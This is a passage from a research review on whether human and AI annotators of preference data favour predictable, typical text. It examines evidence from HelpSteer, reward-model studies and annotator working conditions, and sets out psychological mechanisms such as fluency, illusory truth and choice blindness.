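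To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each response for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the response with the higher log-probability per token also had the higher helpfulness rating. α was 0.57 with probabilities from the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5. Both standard errors were about 0.07, so the results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

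If one response is more probable than the other by one standard deviation, it gets the higher helpfulness rating about 59% of the time (odds of 1.42 to 1 with Llama's probabilities and 1.47 to 1 with GLM's). This is slightly more than the 56% in the bread example.

However, two equally correct responses can differ in quality. Of two correct answers about removing a wine stain, one may give all the steps in order while the other omits how long to soak the cloth. An annotator should rate the complete answer as more helpful. If complete, well-organised answers also tend to be more probable, α will be positive even if no annotator is biased. HelpSteer's annotators also rated coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Zhang and colleagues matched the pairs only on correctness.

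A second analysis suggests that typicality was related to quality in this dataset. Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness. The estimates of α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49, but the odds ratios per standard deviation rose to 1.80 and 1.83. This could happen only if log-probabilities differed about twice as much across all pairs as in the matched ones. Responses that differed in correctness must therefore have differed more in typicality than the matched responses did, and the same may be true of responses that differed in clarity or completeness.

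The estimate is also surprisingly large for an effect of reading ease. The published figures imply that one standard deviation was about 0.6 nats (0.9 bits) per token, or roughly one bit per word. At the rates found in reading research, predictability alone would shorten reading time by only 1% or 2%. Yet to win 59% of comparisons, a response needs an advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations in judged quality, nearly as much as repetition adds to the perceived truth of a claim. Readers may feel differences in ease that do not show up in reading times, but the ease that comes from predictability seems unlikely to explain the whole preference.

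Zhang and colleagues also derive how such a bias would affect a trained model. If training maximises the reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to π(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true / β), where γ = 1 + α/β. When γ is above 1, probable responses gain probability at the expense of rare ones, so a model asked for a joke may keep telling the same one. But the estimate of α can't be used directly in this formula, because they fitted it to the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If β is 0.1, inserting 0.57 gives a γ of 6.7. For responses of 200 tokens, the equivalent weight on the total is 0.57/200, which gives a γ of only 1.03.

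### More probable responses in four datasets

Zhang and colleagues then took 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets and counted how often a base model assigned a higher probability to the preferred response than to the other one. They used five base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the results from their chart.

| Dataset | Who chose | Lowest and highest rate | Average of five models |
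|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6% to 56.4% | 53.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% to 60.8% | 58.6% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% to 60.2% | 58.8% |
| Skywork Preference | Mixed | 58.8% to 61.7% | 59.9% |

The paper's text gives the rates as 4 to 12 percentage points above chance, but the lowest in its chart is 1.6 points above. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points, so the lowest rate for summaries is consistent with no preference. The other rates are above chance, but this test does not control for correctness.

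In seven of the eight comparisons between a small and a large model from the same family, the larger model's probabilities agreed with the choices more often, and the eighth was a tie. This fits poorly with the ease explanation, because smaller models usually predict reading times better. Larger models encode more facts and better predict what a competent writer would say next, so their higher agreement may partly reflect the quality of the text. The differences were all below four points, so this evidence is weak.

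The result can reverse if researchers measure probability differently. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, tested four chat models on another preference dataset, AlpacaFarm. The preferred response had the higher probability per token in 53% or 54% of pairs, but the higher total probability in only 40% to 42%. Each extra token lowers the total, and preferred responses are usually longer. These models had already received preference training, so their rates are not directly comparable with those of base models.

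### Length and format

Averaging over tokens does not remove the influence of length. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) finds that longer responses tend to have a higher average log-probability. One reason is that the opening words of a text are hard to predict, and they make up a smaller share of a long text. In an extreme case, Nik Khah and Bahreini scored short stories without their prompts, and one story, the single word "Silence", had a surprisal of 6.2 nats per token.

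Annotators also tend to prefer longer responses. In about 50,000 votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *From Lists to Emojis* that preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the choices, the averages were 198 and 175. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that winning responses were also longer in comparisons of clinical answers, though longer answers were not necessarily safer. An annotator may prefer a longer answer because it is more complete. If its length also raises its average log-probability, an analysis that ignores length will count the annotator's choice as a preference for typical text. Zhang and colleagues' HelpSteer model did not include length.

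Formatting could have a similar effect, since the symbols that produce lists and headings are easy to predict. *From Lists to Emojis* removed one feature at a time from responses and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the two versions. The model preferred the version with bold type in 89.5% of cases and the one with a list in about 76%. People's choices in existing preference data also favoured bold type and lists, though usually less strongly. UltraFeedback showed weaker format biases than the other datasets, perhaps because GPT-4 had to score qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately. But UltraFeedback's typicality rates are still about as high as HelpSteer2's, so formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

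A feature can be more common in preferred responses without being something people want. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) showed this with controlled rewrites in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. In a sample of Skywork's data, responses with jargon were preferred to responses without it 54.4% of the time, a lean about as strong as the one towards typical summaries. The researchers then had a language model rewrite responses to add jargon, length, lists, flattery or vagueness. The model also rewrote each altered response to remove the feature, so both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs.

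On average, these features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with those of reward models trained on Skywork's data. People and reward models mostly agreed about lists, but disagreed in more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. The reward models had apparently learned to value features that people did not want for their own sake. Typicality could be another such feature, so a rate of 54% or 60% in ordinary preference data does not show that people would choose the more typical of two versions if the two were otherwise the same.

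### Labels from AI

GPT-4 made the choices in UltraFeedback, so a human reader's feeling of ease cannot have influenced them directly. The preferred response was still the more probable one as often as in HelpSteer2, and more often than in the human choices between summaries. A correlation between preference and probability can therefore appear even when no human makes the choices. The datasets contain different tasks and responses, so these results don't show that GPT-4 favours typical text more than people do.

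GPT-4 may have learned a human bias from the preference data used in its training. Typical responses may also be better, in ways that both people and GPT-4 can detect. Or AI judges may favour text that is predictable to them, independently of any human bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that AI judges gave responses from their own model family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, compared with −1.38 for responses from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the judges' preference for their own family by 61%. The paper cautions that predictability may partly reflect quality, so AI judges, like people, may favour predictable text partly because it is better.

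Probability is also far from a perfect predictor of preference. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), an AI judge's preferences correlated at only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, a measure that rises with average surprisal. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) describes crude generators that produce artificially predictable text. Three of four AI judges ranked all of these generators below every properly trained one. In the equation with a single α, higher probability always raises the reward, which cannot be true of text like this.

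A judge that prefers padded answers could appear to prefer typical text, because the stock phrases in padding are easy to predict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) expanded answers with text that was mostly filler. Several AI judges preferred the longer versions, while Claude slightly preferred the originals.

If models learn from preference data that typical text is better, training on those data should make them favour it more when they act as judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They had a model from each stage of training compare 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family. When they asked which story was better, training never raised a model's estimated preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point over its base model's.

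The experiment could have missed an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair, whereas an α of 0.57 would imply a preference of about 5 or 6 points for pairs with the same difference in predictability. Training therefore does not seem to have given these judges a bias that large. But the study used only ten prompts and small models, and Zephyr learned from GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback, so its results are weak evidence about human annotators. OLMo-2's base model already favoured the more predictable story by 2 or 3 points before any training on preferences.

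Training made the models' own stories more predictable. When scored by a base model from the other family, the trained OLMo-2 models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token than the base version's, and Zephyr's were 24% to 25% less surprising. Almost all of this change came from training on example answers, before preference training. But when scored by their own family's final model, the stories became still more predictable after preference training, so that stage may have strengthened a style particular to the family. A model's conventional prose is therefore weak evidence that annotators prefer such prose.

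### Frequent words in reward models

Reward models provide a different kind of evidence, because researchers can use them to score any text. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They also asked about the "best" and the "worst" thing. Most of the models gave higher scores to words more common in English, which the researchers compare to the mere exposure effect.

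Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, which also confounded Zajonc's word counts. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, controlling for how positive or negative each word was. The table shows how many of the ten models reliably favoured frequent words.

| Question | Without the control | With the control |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| Best thing | 10 | 2 |
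| Worst thing | 7 | 8 |

The preference for frequent words survived the control, but for "best thing" it disappeared in most of the models. The preference also concerns single words given as complete answers, which are very different from the wording of a whole response.

Christian and colleagues suggest that the preference may come from the base models. Developers usually build a reward model by retraining a language model, which already gives common words a higher probability. Some of that tendency may survive the retraining. If so, a reward model could favour typical text even if the annotators whose choices trained it did not.

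A later study supports this possibility. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from different base models on the same preference data. Those built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The base models' own probabilities differed in the same way. The study did not compare common words with rare ones, but it shows that a reward model's preferences can come from somewhere other than its annotators.

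Reward models also differ in which styles they score highly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 4,800 responses. For each of ten language models, it measured the probability that model assigned to a response relative to the other nine. This measure's correlation with reward averaged only about 0.1 in size, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models, in either direction. A reward model may therefore give higher scores to one language model's style and lower scores to another's. But comparing each language model with the others removes most of what makes a text typical for all of them, which is what Zhang and colleagues measured.

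### Attempts to hold quality constant

Other papers have begun to cite Zhang and colleagues' result. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites it as evidence that annotators favour the more probable of equally correct responses. However, nobody seems to have repeated the HelpSteer analysis with controls for length, clarity and completeness, and even then it could miss differences in quality that nobody had rated. *compar:IA* (2026), about a French government site where people compare chatbots, similarly reports that style is hard to separate from what users genuinely want.

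A more direct approach is to create pairs of texts that are equally good but differ in typicality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried and failed to do this with short stories by Zephyr's final model. They first asked the model for stories to which it would give a probability below 10%. The results were no less predictable than its ordinary stories, perhaps because the model wrote melodrama, such as stories about apocalypses, to which a base model may well give a high probability.

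They then made the model choose improbable words more often. This made the stories much less predictable, by 0.77 nats per token, but also worse. The two researchers read four pairs without knowing which story was which, and scored each story from 1 to 5 for coherence and fit to the prompt. All four ordinary stories scored 5, while the altered ones scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. The story that scored 2 includes a map showing a river that "hasn't existed for centuries".

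Finally, they paired ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, though by only about 0.18 nats per token on average. They read four pairs chosen for their large differences, and two of the less predictable stories again contradicted themselves. Across all eight pairs, the researchers judged the more predictable story better six times. They weren't simply choosing the more predictable text, because they judged one less predictable story, which scored 4.5, both better and more creative than its partner. The sample is tiny and the researchers did the rating themselves, but it shows how people can prefer predictable text for good reasons.

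Rewriting text has a similar problem, because it can change clarity and typicality together. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), AI rewrites of personal narratives were more predictable than the originals. GPT-5.4 lowered average perplexity from 22.8 to 17.7, while Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro had smaller effects. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people tended to prefer AI-improved scientific texts to the originals, especially for clarity and excitement, but they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. If those rewrites were also more predictable, the ratings cannot show whether people liked the predictability or the clearer explanation.

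Researchers have had more success separating quality from length than from typicality. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared legal texts designed to differ in quality and chose the better one 66.9% of the time. But the better texts were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the worse text in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and had annotators judge 300 of these new comparisons. An equivalent test of typicality would pair a better, less predictable response with a worse, more predictable one, but no published study of annotators seems to have done this.

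## Which mechanisms can act on annotators

Until someone runs that test, annotators' working conditions are the best guide to which psychological effects could influence them. For example, an effect that needs many repetitions of one text can't influence annotators much if they read each text only once.

### Time, pay and reading load

Published timings range from a few seconds to several minutes per comparison. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) reports an average of just under a minute of active time across 4,200 judgments, and about five minutes more when people explained their reasoning aloud afterwards. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports seven minutes for a plain choice between two long answers to deliberately difficult questions.

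In the HelpSteer3 data of Wang and colleagues, the prompt and any earlier conversation average 2,638 characters and each response averages 1,695, so an annotator comparing two responses has about 1,000 words to read. At a quarter of a second per word, reading them all takes about four minutes. An annotator who finished in one minute would have to skim.

Before choosing between responses, HelpSteer3's annotators rated each one on five scales, including one from simple to complex language, and wrote 50 to 250 words about how helpful it was. They could look up facts online but could not use language models. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier dataset whose guidelines told annotators to search the internet when they were unsure whether an answer was correct. But annotators may not feel unsure about a false claim that reads smoothly. Ease of reading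 could therefore affect which claims they check as well as how they judge them, though this is an inference that nobody seems to have tested.

Information about pay is sparse. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost of an annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, for 10 seconds to 5 minutes of work, but the annotators may not have received all of that. Of HelpSteer3's two vendors, Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local living costs, while Translated pays at least the local minimum wage. Paying annotators per pair would reward speed. In the experiments on truth, paying people for accuracy did not make them less susceptible to repetition.

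How much model prose annotators read varies widely between projects. Skywork's team of fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week for about nine months, which works out to an average of at least 4,000 to 6,000 pairs each, or 8,000 to 12,000 responses. HelpSteer3 had more than 6,400 annotators and three to five judgments per pair, so the average annotator contributed only about 20 to 30 judgments to the published data. The original *HelpSteer* (2023), from which Zhang and colleagues estimated the preference for typical text, falls in between. Its roughly 200 annotators in the United States rated 37,120 responses, or about 190 each.

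Annotators' backgrounds vary too. In HelpSteer3's general subset, 85% of annotators were in the United States, Britain or Canada. In the coding subset only 36% were, and another 35% were in India or Egypt. Country is a poor guide to first language, but a smaller share of the coding annotators probably found conventional English idiom easy to read.

### Careless choices

An annotator who is tired or in a hurry may not judge every pair properly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe this with a simple model. With probability η the annotator judges a pair carefully, and otherwise they guess at random. If careful annotators choose the conventional answer with probability p, then:

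P(conventional answer chosen) = η × p + (1 − η) × 1/2

Random guessing weakens a bias toward easy text. With p = 0.56 and η = 0.8, annotators choose the conventional answer 54.8% of the time instead of 56%.

But real carelessness may not be random. People who want to save effort may choose the response that reads more smoothly, or the one that is easier to defend in the written justification. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) starts from a similar idea about people who check labels suggested by AI. It predicts that they will correct fewer labels when each correction takes more work, and that their first impressions will affect how much they trust the suggestions.

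Companies can't easily detect careless annotators by having an expert repeat some of their work. Suppose that on close pairs, a careful annotator and an expert each have a 60% chance of preferring the first response. They will agree 52% of the time. An annotator who guesses on a fifth of the pairs will agree with the expert 51.6% of the time. Liu and colleagues calculate that even an ideal check would need 100 to 500 choices per annotator in three of the four datasets they examined.

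They recommend giving annotators some pairs twice instead. If a careful annotator repeats the same choice 95% of the time, one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs does so only 86% of the time, a much larger difference. But this check would completely miss a bias toward easy text, because annotators who always choose the easier response are perfectly consistent.

### Choice blindness

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives grounds for doubting that annotators' written reasons are a better way to find out what influenced them. Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of short responses from a public preference dataset. On some pairs, the next page showed the chosen response and asked for a justification. On four of the 20 pairs, it secretly showed the rejected response, under a heading that called it the participant's choice.

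Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap "choice blindness", and earlier researchers found it with photographs of faces and with moral opinions. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

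Language models sorted the 200 justifications by content, and Wu checked the results. The justification described the swapped response in 21% of cases, as in the Lucifer example, and the response the participant had originally chosen in 34.5%. Another 35.5% were too vague to match to either response, such as "Good response. I like it".

The experiment tested whether people remembered what they had chosen, not whether they would choose it again, so it does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. A third of the justifications suggest that some of the original preference remained. The page showed only one response, whereas annotation software often keeps both on screen. With both visible, people would probably notice more of the swaps.

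The result does weaken one kind of evidence against a fluency effect. A language model classified the reasons HelpSteer2's annotators gave, and found that 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness, while 8% discussed how simple or complex the language was. Wang and colleagues take the low figure for style as a sign that annotators followed the guidelines and concentrated on substance. But people may also leave out an influence because they are unaware of it. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned its position.

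### Preferences formed on the spot

Ease of processing would have most influence on annotators who have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in two datasets where people had rated content from 0 to 100. In one, an annotator saw the same exchange three times. The user wrote "Hello", the model offered to help, and the annotator rated the response 10, 50 and 100. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues think this annotator may have found the answer balanced once and evasive the other time.

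In the other dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts meant much the same but used different words, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

These examples show that wording can change a judgment when the meaning stays nearly the same, but not that easier wording gets better ratings. Ratings from 0 to 100 may also be less stable than a choice between two responses, and 70.8% of the ratings for equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other.

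The way a company collects judgments can affect them too. HelpSteer3's Scale AI annotators tended to call one response "better", while Translated's more often gave verdicts close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier. Before any filtering, HelpSteer2's annotators agreed only moderately, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On many pairs, therefore, a slight influence such as ease of reading could affect the verdict.

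Developers might not notice a bias towards conventional answers. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels at random and trained reward models on them, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points in one of the two models tested. If annotators choose the conventional answer in 56% of ties instead of 50%, the bias changes 6% of the labels on those pairs. Unlike random errors, these changes all favour conventional answers.

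The same experiments suggest another way for a reward model to acquire such a preference. As the labels became noisier, the correlation between the model's scores and length rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% were reversed. If noise has a similar effect on other surface features, a reward model could come to favour typical text even if no annotator prefers it. This is an inference, because Wu did not measure typicality.

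### A familiar style

Mere exposure to a particular response could matter only when a company repeats a pair as a check, and then both responses are familiar.

If Zajonc's logarithmic rule applied to styles and to very large numbers of exposures, an annotator who read 10,000 responses in nine months would gain half of the total increase in liking for their style from the first 100. At Skywork's rate, reading those 100 would take a few days. The average HelpSteer3 annotator read about 40 to 60 responses for the project, so most of any liking they had for chatbot prose must have come from elsewhere.

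This effect would make new annotators' preference for stock chatbot phrasing grow quickly and then level off. If boredom outweighed the effect, the preference would fall. Researchers could look for either pattern in data with annotator identities and timestamps, but they would have to rule out other reasons for judgments to change over time.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that strain from distressing or exhausting work may change what annotators prefer, perhaps in favour of emotionally validating responses. To use invented figures, if a fifth of judgments came from annotators in this state, and strain moved their choices by 15 percentage points, the overall rate would change by 3 points. The proposal is a hypothesis, and the public evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation and the labelling of unsafe material. Strain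 should have its largest effect on prompts about distress, while familiarity with a style should affect all topics.

### Repeated claims and the order of reading

The illusory truth effect can act on annotators only when they have read a claim before, and two responses to one prompt often make the same claims. Both bread answers include the claim that starch crystallises again, so it could seem truer when annotators read it in the second answer. Earlier turns of the conversation can also contain the same claims, and HelpSteer3's annotators read an average of 3.5 turns before the responses.

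The second response's advantage should be small if annotators judge accuracy as they read. In the experiments on truth, judging accuracy at first reading greatly weakened the effect of repetition. The remaining effect would lead annotators to choose the second of two equal responses only about 53% of the time.

Another reason to expect a smaller effect is that a claim made in both responses is equally true in each, so annotators who compare the responses claim by claim will give both the same credit for it. The second response gains only if annotators form a separate impression of how accurate each response sounds.

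In HelpSteer2, the second response had a slight advantage, winning 41.6% of comparisons to the first's 36.5%, with the rest tied after averaging. Excluding ties, it won 53%. The match with the prediction may well be a coincidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators may be more impressed by whatever they read last. The second response also got higher helpfulness ratings, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the same annotators gave those ratings just before they chose.

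HelpSteer3 has more than four times as many pairs and shows no overall advantage for either the first or the second response. The average verdict was −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favour the second response. In the coding subset, the first response did slightly better (−0.128). So any general advantage for the second response must be very small, unless the stronger models came first more often in HelpSteer3.

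Order matters far more to AI annotators. According to *PRIMEAPE* (2026), AI judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the two responses were swapped. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that order alone decided between 8% and 84% of items, with a median of 40%. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* tended to favour the first response, whereas repeated claims should favour the second.

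To isolate the effect of repeated claims on people, researchers would need to randomize the order of the two responses in each pair. If repetition causes the second response's advantage, that advantage should be largest when both responses make the same points and should disappear when they share no claims. An effect of recency alone would not depend on this overlap.

### Ease of meaning, plain wording and layout

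Conceptual fluency could act on almost every comparison, because two responses are rarely equally easy to understand. It is also the hardest mechanism to detect, because annotators are told to reward clarity. HelpSteer3's form has a box for awkward phrasing. An annotator might tick it for the unusual bread answer, in which the loaf "sets around" crystals, and would be following the instructions.

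Even a small fluency effect could influence many comparisons. Under HelpSteer2's guidelines, annotators use "slightly better" only when two responses are equally correct and follow instructions equally well, and minor differences in clarity can decide between them. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the final verdict favoured one response 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that direct comparison picks up finer differences in quality, but some of those differences could be in how easy the responses are to read.

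The separate clarity and correctness scales offer a way to tell bias from legitimate preference. If annotators only value clarity, rewriting a response in easier words should raise its clarity rating and leave its correctness rating unchanged. If they also take ease as a sign of truth, the correctness rating should rise too, even though the facts are the same.

Plain wording might also change how competent a response seems, though the direction is uncertain. Simpler text made the writer seem more intelligent in Oppenheimer's experiments but slightly less intelligent in Markowitz's. Annotators could therefore find a plain response clearer but less expert, and an overall verdict would not show both judgments.

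Both responses appear in the same font, so font cannot affect which one an annotator prefers, but layout can. The HelpSteer2 guidelines called for software that displays lists, tables and other formatting properly, and they ranked good formatting above clarity. They also allowed the strongest verdict, "much better", for a major difference in readability and formatting. An annotator who prefers the response with tidy headings may therefore be following the guidelines.

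Relative fluency depends on comparison, and annotators do compare responses. In HelpSteer2, 98% of the written justifications mention both responses. However, both responses usually come from language models. HelpSteer3 used 17 models, with a different model for each response in a pair. If most of these models write in a similar conventional style, the two responses will be about equally easy to process.

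### Whether annotators would correct for ease

To discount ease of processing, annotators have to notice it and decide that it is irrelevant. Seeing both responses helps them notice it, as does rating the complexity of the language before choosing, which HelpSteer3's annotators did. But the guidelines tell them to prefer answers that are easier to understand, so annotators have no reason to ignore ease when they judge clarity. They would need to ignore it only when they judge correctness, and the guidelines don't ask them to make that distinction.

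If annotators can discount how easily they process a response, warning them that familiar phrasing may make it seem more accurate should reduce their preference for such phrasing. A general reminder to be careful would probably do less, since general warnings did little to reduce the illusory truth effect.

The table lists the mechanisms. All the predicted traces are inferred from experiments outside annotation. In the third column, "documented" means that published guidelines or data directly support the entry.

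| Mechanism | Condition | Met in annotation? | Predicted trace (inference) | Evidence from annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure to one response | The same text appears repeatedly | Rarely (inference) | Liking rises when a response reappears | No known test |
| Liking for a familiar style | Many texts share a style | Yes for long-serving annotators, doubtful for others (inference from workloads) | Preference for stock phrasing grows early, then levels off or falls | No known test |
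| Illusory truth | The annotator has read the claim before | Yes when responses overlap (inference) | The second response gains, most where claims overlap | Slight advantage in HelpSteer2, none overall in HelpSteer3 |
| Conceptual fluency | One response is easier to understand | Yes (inference), and guidelines reward clarity (documented) | Easier wording raises correctness ratings when facts are equal | Annotators favour more probable text, but its quality may differ |
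| Plain wording and competence | Annotators judge command of the subject | Probably (inference) | Plain wording changes perceived expertise separately from clarity | No direct test |
| Font and print contrast | Responses differ in print | No (inference) | None | None needed |
| Relative fluency | Annotators compare texts that differ in ease | Comparison yes (documented), size of difference unknown | A response wins more often against a harder one of equal quality | No direct test |
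| Discounting | Annotators notice ease and treat it as irrelevant | Partly (inference) | A specific warning reduces the preference for easy text | No direct test |
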